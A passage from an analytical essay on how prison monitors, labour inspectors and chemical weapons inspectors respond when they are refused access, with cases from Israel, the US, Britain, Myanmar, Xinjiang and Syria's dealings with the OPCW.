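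The ICRC's prison visits in Myanmar had stopped more than a year before it spoke publicly. By then it had little access left to lose in the prisons, and private talks had produced nothing. The order of events therefore doesn't support the claim that publicity leads to a loss of access, though people often cite Myanmar as evidence for it.

### Israel's exclusion of the Red Cross

Before Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, Israel routinely told the ICRC which Palestinians it was holding and let delegates visit them. It stopped both after the attack. According to *Israel's top court lifts ban on Red Cross visits to jailed Palestinians* (AlTaher, 2026), the ban prevented detainees from reporting ill-treatment or contacting their families.

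One justification for the ban was that Hamas was denying the ICRC access to Israeli hostages. Many Israelis understandably found this intolerable, but detainees in Israeli prisons had no control over it. Swan (2026), in *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel’s Supreme Court demands*, pointed out that the ban also stayed in place after the hostages had come home under the October 2025 agreement.

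While the ICRC kept negotiating, four human rights organisations, including the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, petitioned the Supreme Court. In June 2026 the court struck down the blanket ban, citing its lack of legal basis, decades of practice and the violation of detainees' rights, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*. Visits were to resume under procedures similar to those in place before the attack.

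The visits did not resume. In August the prison service drew up a procedure that restricted them, which angered the Association for Civil Rights, according to Israel National News' *Haaretz against Ben Gvir* (2026). On 9 September an ICRC team toured a military detention facility and held a technical meeting there, but had no contact with any detainee (ICRC, 2026). The tour therefore met none of the ICRC's conditions for a visit.

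Later that month the Supreme Court found that the government was violating the June ruling. It told the government to allow visits "without undue delay" and to explain by 11 October how it would do so. In late October the ICRC confirmed that Israel had given it a list of the Palestinians in Israeli detention, including people from Gaza. According to The Yeshiva World's *RED CROSS DEVELOPMENT*, this was the first such comprehensive disclosure since the attack. The ICRC began calling families.

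A name on a list means a great deal to a family that had heard nothing for three years, although it doesn't show how the prisoner is being treated. On 2 November the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, told a Palestinian diplomat that her organisation was in daily contact with the authorities about restoring visits, according to *Palestinian envoy, ICRC president discuss conditions of Palestinian detainees in Israeli jails* by the Palestinian news agency WAFA. Libnanews' *Détenus palestiniens* (2026) reported that the visits had still not restarted a day later.

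The list came after the court's deadline, so the lawsuit probably helped, but the ICRC was holding private talks at the same time, and outsiders can't separate the effects of the two. The case also shows how much a court's power depends on the government's willingness to obey. Cobb's order led to access within weeks, at least until the department rewrote the rule, but Israel's highest court had ruled twice, and five months after the first ruling no delegate had interviewed a prisoner.

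### Does silence shelter abusers?

Critics of the ICRC argue that a government can abuse prisoners, receive a confidential complaint and continue the abuse, while telling the world that the Red Cross visits its jails. The worst example of the ICRC keeping silent came in October 1942, when its governing committee decided against a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war, although its members already knew something of the deportation and killing of Jews. The ICRC has since called its record in the Holocaust its greatest failure.

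Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, is a more recent example. ICRC delegates saw guards mistreating prisoners there in October 2003, broke off their visit and complained to the authorities. The American army opened its criminal investigation the following January, after a soldier handed over photographs. The public saw the photographs in April, and newspapers obtained the ICRC's report only through a leak in May. Although the delegates had correctly reported the abuse months before the investigation, the photographs did far more to force a response.

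The ICRC's defenders reply that publicity would end the visits and deprive prisoners of the only outsider they can talk to. This is plausible for governments that have no duty to admit anyone, but harder to show for every government. The United States went on admitting the ICRC to its military prisons after the 2004 leak, though the ICRC had not leaked the report and protested about the leak. Most of the governments that the European torture-prevention committee publicly criticised continued to let it in, but they had signed a treaty that allows such statements.

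Outsiders cannot measure how well private persuasion works, because the evidence is in the confidential reports. The ICRC may have stopped many beatings that the public will never hear about, or it may have spent years reporting the same beatings without effect. Its silence in exchange for access is easiest to defend where delegates can keep returning to check whether their complaints changed anything. It also depends on other people being free to speak, such as former prisoners and the organisations that sued in Israel.

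The case for silence is much weaker once a government has shut the ICRC out, because confidentiality protects what delegates learn inside, and they can't learn anything there if they can't get in. The ICRC says publicly that it lacks access in Israel. It has been more careful about assigning blame, perhaps because it also needs Israel's cooperation to work in Gaza and the West Bank. A government that controls several kinds of access can keep monitors quiet about one by threatening another.

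## Labour inspectors: warrants, penalties and presumptions

Unlike prison monitors, labour inspectors who are refused entry to a private workplace can return with a court order or the police. These remedies work less well against an employer that can afford to litigate, and they don't work at all when a state keeps the inspectors out.

### The international standard

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote. By May 2016, 145 countries, not including the United States, had ratified its *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce* (1947), which gives inspectors the right described earlier to enter freely and without notice.

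Article 12 also lets inspectors enter by day any premises that they have "reasonable cause to believe" are subject to inspection ("The World and Japan" Database). An employer therefore can't keep them out just by denying that anyone works there.

Article 15 forbids inspectors from revealing who complained or hinting that a complaint prompted the visit. This protects workers if the employer turns the inspector away and has time to look for the person who complained.

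Article 18 requires countries to set and enforce "adequate penalties" for obstructing inspectors. It doesn't define "adequate", so national practice varies a good deal.

### An Idaho plumbing firm asks for a warrant

On 11 September 1975, an inspector from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and refused entry when the inspector had none. The government obtained a court order three months later, but Barlow refused again and went to court himself.

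Barlow won by five votes to three in the US Supreme Court in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). The majority held that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. It feared that without warrants, inspectors would have "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when. It left an exception for trades with a long history of close regulation, such as liquor and firearms, where owners accept inspection when they enter the business.

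The court also made the warrant easy to get. OSHA doesn't have to suspect a violation if it can show that it chose the workplace under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how workers are spread across industries in an area. Lawyers call this administrative probable cause. In 2024 the cannabis grower Curaleaf blocked an inspection of its New Jersey site, which OSHA had selected for its high injury rate. Bloomberg Law's *Cannabis Facility Loses Bid to Block Biden-Era OSHA Inspection* (2025) reports that a judge upheld the warrant because OSHA had followed a neutral plan.

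The three dissenting judges in the Barlow's case thought the inspections needed no warrant, but that if they did, the government should have to show ordinary probable cause. They had a point, since a warrant that requires no suspicion gives an employer limited protection. Such a warrant does make it harder for an inspector to single out an employer unfairly, and it shows the employer what the search covers.

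The government had warned that employers would fix or hide hazards while the inspector was away getting a warrant. The Supreme Court replied that OSHA could get the warrant without telling the employer and then return unannounced. Six months later a lower court ruled that OSHA's regulations did not allow this, so OSHA (1980) changed them.

Officials can now also get a warrant before their first visit. The regulation on FindLaw suggests doing so when the employer has refused before, when the site is far from the office, or when the inspection needs special equipment or an outside expert.

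### From the gate to a contempt ruling

OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* and the regulation set out what happens after a refusal:

1. The inspector leaves, or inspects only what the employer accepts, and records who refused, when, for what stated reason and in front of which witnesses.
2. If the agency's lawyers are to seek the warrant, the local office sends them the file within 48 hours of deciding to apply.
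3. A judge issues the warrant. If the visit followed a complaint, the warrant normally covers only the conditions complained of.
4. The inspector returns, normally within 24 hours of receiving the warrant.
5. If the employer still objects, the inspector asks whether he is refusing to comply with the warrant, then leaves and reports back. The government can then ask a court to hold the employer in contempt, meaning to punish him for disobeying its order.

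Inspectors never force their way in. They can ask for a US Marshal, an officer who enforces federal court orders, but only in unusual circumstances, such as a risk of violence.

An employer risks little by refusing inspectors entry the first time. The US government's guidance, *Safety inspections*, tells employers that they have the right to require a warrant. Defying the warrant is riskier, as a Kansas City foundry found in 2015. State health officials had reported a high level of lead in one of its workers' blood. The owner, Darrell Stone, turned inspectors away on 27 March and again on 7 April, when they had a warrant. They came back later that day with marshals, but the foundry and its safety consultants began obstructing them again once the marshals had left.

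The inspectors finished only after government lawyers began contempt proceedings, according to the US Department of Labor's *Federal court finds Martin Foundry, owners and consultants in contempt*. The court fined the foundry and Stone $1,000 each and three consultants $2,000 each, and made them jointly repay $10,778 in costs. Safety News Alert's *Owner, consultants disobey order to allow OSHA inspection* reported that OSHA believed this was its first criminal contempt finding over a refused inspection.

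A daily fine puts more pressure on an employer because it grows until the inspectors get in. A judge fined All-Feed, an Illinois pet food company, $500 a day until it let OSHA measure its workers' exposure to dust and noise over full shifts, according to ISHN's *Judge orders pet food company to let OSHA in*. All-Feed tried to limit the time and conditions of the inspections. The court ordered it to pay $31,000, equal to 62 days at that rate, plus legal fees, according to ISHN's *Company that prevented OSHA inspection held in contempt, fined*.

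OSHA was also seeking $758,450 from All-Feed for alleged safety violations. Paying the $31,000 contempt fine doesn't keep inspectors out for good, because the warrant procedure can start again and the judge can raise the fine. If it did, an employer who expected much larger safety penalties might happily pay it.

### Employers that can afford to litigate

A company with good lawyers can gain time by challenging the warrant. In July 2021, OSHA learned of a March accident at Anthony Marano, a Chicago company. In August a judge paused the inspection warrant while considering the company's objections, and ordered the company not to alter or destroy evidence, according to vLex's *In re Anthony Marano*. The judge then refused to block the warrant, and the company appealed. The two sides were back before the district court in December 2022, according to the US District Court for the Northern District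 of Illinois' *In re Establishment Inspection of Anthony Marano Company* (2022). An order to preserve evidence reduces the harm from delay, but it can't preserve workers' memories.

The delivery company UPS resisted inspectors with more success. In August 2024 OSHA obtained warrants for two UPS sites in Delaware after an employee at each had gone to hospital with heat exhaustion. UPS would not let inspectors put heat monitors in its delivery trucks. Its lawyer questioned whether OSHA had authority over trucks on public roads, and whether the warrant covered anything beyond the site. OSHA's warrant applications had mentioned only devices for sampling employees, which left room for this argument, according to the US District Court for the District of Delaware's *United Parcel Service, Inc. v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2026).

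An OSHA lawyer raised the possibility of calling in the marshals, but the agency let the warrants expire on 10 September. A Texas warrant that did cover trucks also expired unused later that month. Legal observers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OSHA's Dropped UPS Safety Warrants Point to Long-Game Strategy* (2024) thought OSHA was trying to preserve its inspection powers, presumably because a defeat in court could have limited those powers at other companies too.

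UPS sued anyway, asking for a permanent ban on such monitoring. The judge waited through the summer of 2025 to see whether OSHA would try again, and it didn't, according to Bloomberg Law's *UPS No Longer at Risk of OSHA Heat Stress Probe, Judge Rules* (2026). In March 2026 he dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute, OnLabor (2026) reported. OSHA never measured the heat in UPS's trucks.

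### Britain punishes the first refusal

British inspectors don't need a warrant to enter a workplace, and anyone who intentionally obstructs them commits an offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. On 11 February 2025, two inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, saw people climbing from an excavator bucket onto the roof of a cottage in Staffordshire. The site manager, David Lane, told the inspectors that his name was James Bond, that the workers were unpaid friends and relatives, and that the inspectors had no right to be there. He then threatened them with violence, and they left.

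They returned a week later with police officers, according to HSE. Lane still refused to identify himself and told his workers not to talk. In January 2026 a court convicted him in his absence, fined him £3,000 and ordered him to pay £7,650 in costs and surcharge.

The British rule makes an employer liable from the first refusal, but it didn't get inspectors back on site much sooner than a warrant would have. In Staffordshire they returned after a week, and OSHA returned to the Kansas City foundry with a warrant after eleven days, but roofers can finish a dangerous job in either period.

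Fines for withholding information can be smaller still. In November 2025 a court fined a Cornish roofer, Steven Hendry, £400 for failing to answer an inspector's questions and made him pay £3,852 in costs. It also ordered him to supply the information by 1 March 2026, HSE reported. The order matters more than the fine, because without it Hendry could have paid and still withheld the information.

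The regulator makes more than 13,000 inspections a year and describes prosecutions like Lane's as rare. Most employers on both sides of the Atlantic seem to let inspectors in. The penalties may be one reason, but many employers probably also see little point in refusing an inspector who will come back.

### Myanmar and the inquiry from across the border

The ILO cannot get a warrant against a government. Its strongest form of investigation is a commission of inquiry, usually three independent experts who examine a complaint that a country is breaking a labour convention it has ratified. It set up only 13 between 1919 and the latest one on Myanmar, according to Frontier Myanmar's *UN probe finds Myanmar army using forced labour*.

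Myanmar's military rulers have kept out two such commissions. The first, which reported in 1998, heard about 250 witnesses, many of them in neighbouring countries, and found that the authorities used forced labour widely and systematically. The ILO appointed the second in March 2022, a year after the army overthrew the elected government. The commission wrote to the military authorities three times seeking their cooperation. They did not let it visit, but they sent some information in July 2023, a month before it finished its report.

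According to the ILO's *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023), the second commission met in Geneva, Bangkok and New Delhi, and drew on written submissions and testimony from 107 witnesses. It took steps to protect people who spoke to it. It found that the authorities had killed, tortured and jailed trade unionists, that union leaders could no longer organise workers, and that the army was still using forced labour.

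Refusing entry did little to hide these abuses because they affected large numbers of people, some of whom had left the country. Witnesses who escape may not be typical of those who stayed, and they can't tell investigators what is happening inside an army camp today. But the government could have corrected any errors by letting the commission in, and it chose not to.

### What Article 33 added

If a country fails to carry out a commission's recommendations, Article 33 of the ILO's constitution lets the Governing Body propose whatever action it thinks "wise and expedient" to the organisation's annual conference. The ILO first used this power in 2000, against Myanmar. The conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country and make sure that these did not support forced labour, but it left each member to decide what to do.

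Myanmar's government issued a stronger order against forced labour in October 2000, weeks before the ILO's measures took effect. It let in a high-level ILO team in 2001 and a permanent liaison officer in 2002. In 2007 it agreed to a system for victims to complain to the ILO. The ILO lifted its remaining restrictions in 2013, the year the Red Cross resumed its prison visits.

This is the best evidence that Article 33 can restore access, though it took years and the ILO did not act alone. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, and the generals began wider political reforms in 2011. The timing of the October order suggests the threat of action had some effect before anyone cut trade.

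The ILO next used Article 33 in June 2023, against Belarus. A commission had made recommendations on trade union rights there in 2004. The European Union withdrew trade preferences from Belarus in 2007 over violations of those rights, but the government dissolved the main independent unions in 2022, and the ILO's resolution did not lead it to restore them.

In June 2025 the conference again invoked Article 33 against Myanmar, by consensus. It was the third use of the article in the organisation's history, according to ITUC-Asia Pacific's *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The resolution asks members to review investments and supply chains that may help the military, and also covers weapons, jet fuel and money (Fortify Rights, 2025).

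Myanmar's labour ministry called the ILO resolution politically motivated and said it would not affect any business, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). The ministry had an obvious reason to say so, but the resolution's effect does depend on what ILO members do. Its effect on trade will be hard to isolate because, according to Just Style, several clothing brands had already stopped buying from Myanmar when the commission reported.

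### Xinjiang, where auditors stopped going

Fewer witnesses can leave Xinjiang, a region of western China. The authorities there have detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a huge scale and run programmes that place them in jobs. Researchers and governments have concluded that many of these workers can't refuse the jobs, but China denies using forced labour. Xinjiang matters to foreign buyers because it grows roughly a fifth of the world's cotton and makes much of the polysilicon used in solar panels.

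Western companies used to send private auditors to check their suppliers in Xinjiang. In 2020 several auditing organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, said they would no longer carry out labour audits there. Auditors could still get into some factories, but workers who feared the police could not safely tell them the truth. The ICRC similarly refuses to visit prisoners unless it can talk to them in private.

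An audit under these conditions cannot reliably rule out forced labour. In 2023, auditors commissioned by Volkswagen reported no sign of it at a plant the company part-owned in Xinjiang. But Markus Löning, whose consultancy managed the audit, acknowledged that workers could not have revealed forced labour in an interview even if they had known of it. Volkswagen announced the sale of the plant the following year.

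### Reversing the burden of proof

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, but customs officials ordinarily need evidence before they can stop a shipment. Since June 2022, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act has required them to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or made by a company on a government list, and to keep those goods out.

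An importer whose shipment customs has detained can respond in two ways. It can trace the supply chain and show that nothing in the goods came from Xinjiang or a listed company, in which case the presumption doesn't apply. Otherwise it must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than "more likely than not", that no forced labour went into the goods, and it must also answer all of customs' questions and follow official guidance on checking suppliers. Goods that fail both tests can't enter the country, though the importer may be able to send them elsewhere.

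The second route is close to impossible in practice because the importer would need credible evidence from inside Xinjiang, which reputable auditors won't provide. Nearly all the goods that customs has released took the first route.

By August 2025, US customs had stopped about 16,700 shipments worth nearly $3.7 billion and turned away more than 10,000 of them. Much of the value was in electronics, including solar panels, shipped from Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. The law covers these goods because a panel assembled in Vietnam may contain polysilicon from Xinjiang.

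### Who pays for the missing inspection?

The main objection is that the presumption also harms innocent suppliers. A Xinjiang factory whose workers are all there by choice can't prove it, and its Uyghur employees may lose their jobs when American buyers leave. An importer elsewhere may have clean goods but poor records of where a subcontractor bought its cotton. Even if customs releases the shipment, the importer will have paid for storage and may have missed the selling season.

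The objection is stronger here than it would be against a penalty for refusing inspection. Barlow chose to turn the inspector away, but a factory owner in Xinjiang may want an audit and be unable to let people speak freely to the auditors. The supplier then bears the consequences of restrictions that the Chinese government created.

Defenders of the law reply that without the presumption, the same secrecy would protect every factory that does use forced labour. The act also denies access to only one market, which is easier to justify on incomplete evidence than a criminal conviction would be. These arguments seem persuasive for goods made in Xinjiang, where coercion is widespread and no other check is available. They are weaker for an importer with poor records in a third country, where inspectors can still visit the factory and help establish the facts.

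The law's effect on supply chains is clearer than its effect on Xinjiang. Solar companies set up separate lines for the American market using polysilicon from outside Xinjiang, so they could still sell panels with Xinjiang material to other customers. Some banned goods still enter the United States. In 2024 the testing companies Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences reported traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of 822 products sampled from American and other retailers.

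China has responded by making compliance riskier, not by inviting independent inspectors. In 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates suppliers, and detained five employees. In 2025 China blacklisted PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, after accusing it of boycotting Xinjiang cotton. A company that stops buying from Xinjiang to avoid losing the American market can therefore be punished in China.

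The European Union has a milder rule for its own ban on forced-labour goods, which applies from December 2027. Its authorities must establish that a product involved forced labour, and there is no presumption against any region. But if a company or government refuses to provide information, the authorities may decide on other available evidence. This spares suppliers that cooperate, but officials must build cases about places they may never be able to visit.

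## Chemical weapons: Syria's refusals and the challenge inspection no one has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, comes close to giving inspectors a search warrant against a government. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All the members meet there in a yearly Conference, and a 41-member Executive Council handles business between meetings. The treaty's strongest tool is the challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one, even of Syria under Bashar al-Assad, whose government obstructed the OPCW for years.

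### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any place under another member's control, including undeclared places, and the suspected state must permit it (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The requesting state submits its request to the OPCW's Executive Council and Director-General at the same time. The request must describe the suspected breach and give the information behind the suspicion.

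The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members do not vote to stop it, and no country has a veto. Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, 30 of the 51 council members must instead vote for an inspection before it can take place.

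The timetable comes from Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Hour 0 is when the team arrives at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect. |
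| Hour 0 | The team lands and presents its mandate. |
| By hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. |
| By hour 24 | The host accepts the perimeter that the accuser drew, or proposes another. |
| By hour 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter, and the team starts watching the exits. |
| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate over the perimeter if they still disagree. |
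| By hour 108 | The host gives the team access inside the perimeter that the accuser drew. |

The perimeter is the line around the site where inspectors can watch traffic and sample the air and soil. The host may propose a wider line, but it must enclose the whole requested area. If talks on the perimeter fail, the host's line applies. This keeps the inspectors further back for a few days, but the host must still let them into the requested area by hour 108. The host can manage that access as already described, for example by covering equipment.

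The timetable has some gaps. With the minimum notice, a host has 24 hours before it must start recording departures from the site, and it may do the recording itself until the inspectors arrive there, perhaps a day later. The inspectors can then check lorries leaving the site, but the rules exempt people and their private cars. The host can take up to five days after learning the location to let the inspectors in. That is long enough to remove documents and perhaps some cylinders, though cleaning traces of nerve agent out of drains and concrete is harder.

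The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The team must assess in its report how much access and cooperation the host gave. The Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused the procedure. An accuser that abused it may have to pay some of the costs. The Council can also recommend action to the Conference, which can suspend a member's rights, recommend sanctions or take a grave case to the UN Security Council.

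A state that refuses entry outright breaks the treaty, but no penalty follows automatically. The treaty sets time limits for the steps before inspectors reach the site, but no deadline for the Council or the Conference to act after a refusal. Some members have also given themselves grounds to refuse. For example, an American law of 1998 lets the president deny an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception that the treaty doesn't contain.

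### Why nobody has asked for one

Members have made many accusations against each other. The United States has accused Iran and Russia of breaking the treaty, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

One reason states have not requested a challenge inspection is the fear of finding nothing. In 1993, before the treaty took effect, the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. A search in a Saudi port found none, and China demanded an apology. A clean report from an international team would embarrass the accuser even more, and the suspected state could cite it for years.

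Governments also fear retaliation. The voting rule that makes it hard for governments friendly to Russia to block an inspection there would make it equally hard to block a retaliatory Russian request to inspect an American or British defence laboratory. The inspected government would need 31 votes to stop the inspection and could not vote itself.

A request can also expose intelligence sources. The accuser has to explain its suspicion and, if possible, give the site's coordinates to the nearest second of latitude and longitude. The suspect may then be able to work out which satellite photographed the site or which employee talked.

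Members have preferred milder steps than a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, one member can ask another to explain itself within 10 days. In October 2021, 45 countries asked Russia to explain the nerve-agent poisoning of opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded quickly, but largely with questions of its own.

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, regarded the challenge inspection as the most important part of the treaty. Some officials and analysts have long worried that it will lose its credibility, and therefore its power to deter, if no one uses it. Because no government has ever requested one, the first request would also look like an extraordinary accusation.

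The usual reply is that the procedure deters violations without being used, because a government considering a secret plant knows that inspectors could arrive on 12 hours' notice and may decide not to build it. This is hard to test, since nobody can count the plants that governments decided against building. Syria is some evidence against it. Assad's government hid chemical weapons for more than a decade while every other member had the right to request an inspection, and it may have guessed, correctly, that none of them would. Some proposed AI agreements would copy the procedure and would face the same problem.

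### Syria joins and declares too little

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Assad's forces. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead, and Syria joined the Convention on 14 September. Later that month the Executive Council and the Security Council required Syria to give inspectors immediate access to any site, a far broader right than inspectors have in most member states.

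The first part of Syria's chemical disarmament went well. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries helped ship the chemicals out and destroy them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of every declared facility.

Syria's declaration was incomplete. Since 2014 the OPCW's staff have raised 26 issues with it, and by May 2026 they had resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). One of the 26 concerned about 2,000 bomb casings, which Syria said it had converted into conventional weapons but could not prove it had.

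In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the lead technical expert on the team examining its declaration. The OPCW would not send the team without that expert, and the talks stalled. In early 2023 the OPCW sent a smaller team for limited work. A single visa refusal can justify halting an investigation, because a government that can choose its inspectors can exclude those who know which questions to ask.

### Two weeks to reach Douma

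On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killing about 43 people (Greengarden, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The rebels surrendered the town within days. OPCW inspectors reached Damascus on 14 April, hours after the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites in response to the attack.

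Syrian and Russian officials told the inspectors that Douma wasn't yet safe and offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus instead. On 17 April gunmen fired on a UN security team that had gone ahead to check the route. The inspectors reached the site on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

The danger was real, and attackers had hit an OPCW convoy elsewhere in Syria in 2014. But the officials who cited the danger were also responsible for securing the town. Russian military specialists had also visited the site on 9 April and announced finding no trace of chemical weapons. It is therefore difficult to attribute the whole delay to an inability to provide safe access.

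The inspectors still found chlorine compounds in their samples, and in March 2019 they reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. The delay weakened confidence in the scene more than in the chemical evidence, because nobody independent could say who had touched the scene in the meantime. Russia and Syria insisted that rebels had staged the attack. Two former OPCW inspectors also disputed the findings, and Russia emphasized their objections, but the OPCW stood by its report.

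Greengarden argues that the three Western governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing. One of their targets was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, where an OPCW team had found no banned activity in November 2017. Greengarden quotes the arms control specialist Paul Walker, who asked why the United States had not sent inspectors if its intelligence was specific enough to choose targets.

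The record of inspections at Barzah partly counters his argument. The Council had ordered inspections there twice a year, with access to every building and room. On 19 January 2017, the OPCW told Syria that inspectors would arrive for the first visit on 29 January. Two days before they were due to deploy, Syria asked for a postponement because of "security concerns". It let them in only on 25 February, and they did not inspect every area.

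A challenge inspection would have cut those five weeks to five days. It would have been less useful against chlorine, which has so many industrial uses that the treaty leaves it off its lists of controlled chemicals. Greengarden notes that chlorine counts as a chemical weapon only if someone intends to use it as one. A host may limit the analysis of samples to listed chemicals, so inspectors could have found chlorine cylinders and still had to argue about what they were for.

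Syria was already obliged to give the OPCW access to any site, so a challenge inspection would mainly have added a deadline and a public accusation. Both might have helped, but a government willing to break that broader obligation might also have refused a challenge inspection.

### Naming the perpetrators from outside

Until late 2017, a joint team from the UN and the OPCW investigated who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the government for several of them, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that killed more than 80 people. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council.

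No country has a veto in the OPCW's Conference, and in June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to set up their own Investigation and Identification Team. Syria refused to recognise the team or let it in. Syria and Russia denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Russia also made a serious legal argument that the OPCW was a technical body and that only the Security Council could assign blame, but Russia had just used its veto to stop the Council's own investigators from doing so.

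The team first investigated three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in western Syria. It interviewed witnesses, studied satellite images and medical records, and examined munition fragments and samples that others had collected. The sarin contained impurities that matched the way Syria had made its own stockpile. Inspectors knew what to look for because Syria had let them study that stockpile in 2014, after it joined the treaty, and this made its later refusals less effective.

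In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March and chlorine on its hospital on 25 March.

Russia objected that inspectors had not collected the samples themselves and so could not vouch for them from the start. This is a fair criticism of evidence that has passed through several people's hands in a war, and it is one reason the team compared the samples with other evidence. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. But Syria's government had recaptured Ltamenah in August 2019, while the team was still working, and could have let the team examine the craters.

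### Ninety days, then a vote

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open issues in its declaration. The vote was 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. Syria had done none of these things when the deadline passed in October.

The deadline had no automatic consequence, so the Conference had to hold a new vote. It did so more than six months later, on 21 April 2021, on a French motion, backed by 46 countries, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Oman Observer gives the result as 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Syria, Russia, China and Iran voted against. The motion needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it passed with 85%.

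Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council, and could no longer stand for the Council or hold office. Newsday reported that no member had faced such a sanction before. Syria remained a member, could still attend meetings and submit documents, and kept all its duties under the treaty, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*. Keeping Syria as a member was sensible, because expelling it would have freed it from the obligation to admit inspectors.

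Syria maintained that it had given up its chemical weapons and that Western governments were using the OPCW for political ends. Russia also called the process politicised.

The suspension didn't make Assad comply. The visa dispute began around the time of the vote, and by the time he fell in December 2024 his government had completed none of the three measures. Losing one vote among 193 mattered little to a government already under heavy Western sanctions and protected by Russia. A harsher response would have had to come from the Security Council, where nuclear inspectors had taken the case of North Korea. The Council had promised in 2013 to act if Syria broke its commitments, but acting needed another resolution, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed one that would have imposed sanctions over chemical attacks.

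### What the inspectors found after Assad fell

The new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised to cooperate, and the OPCW began sending teams in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others.

Inspectors made their main discovery in May 2026, when they found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal area and central Syria. They also found chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026). By June the government had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages. It amended Syria's declaration on 15 June.

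These finds confirm that Syria's declaration was incomplete, as the OPCW had said for years, largely on the basis of samples, documents and inconsistencies in Syria's answers. Anyone who had treated the refused visa as a sign that Syria was hiding something would also have been right.

They prove less about individual attacks. A rocket in a store shows that the government had the weapon, which makes it harder to blame rebels for Ghouta, but it doesn't show who gave the order to fire. At the Security Council in June 2026, Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame and said the organisation had "long ago compromised itself". The inspectors now have documents and interviews with former weapons experts, neither of which they had when they investigated Ltamenah, and these may answer some of the questions.

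Because of the years of refusal, inspectors also lost evidence that later access can't recover. Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of Assad's fall, before inspectors could see them. When an OPCW team visited the Aleppo area in January 2026, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location reported to the organisation. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

Inspectors had to leave Syria again in March 2026 because of threats in the region. Security had also been the reason at Douma and Barzah, but this time the government kept in touch with them about witnesses and sites, and they were back at work by early May.

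### Giving the rights back early

Under the 2021 decision, Syria could regain its rights only after completing all three measures. In November 2025, the Conference relaxed this condition, allowing the Executive Council to restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors. Of the 26 issues, 19 were still open then, so Syria would not have met the original condition.

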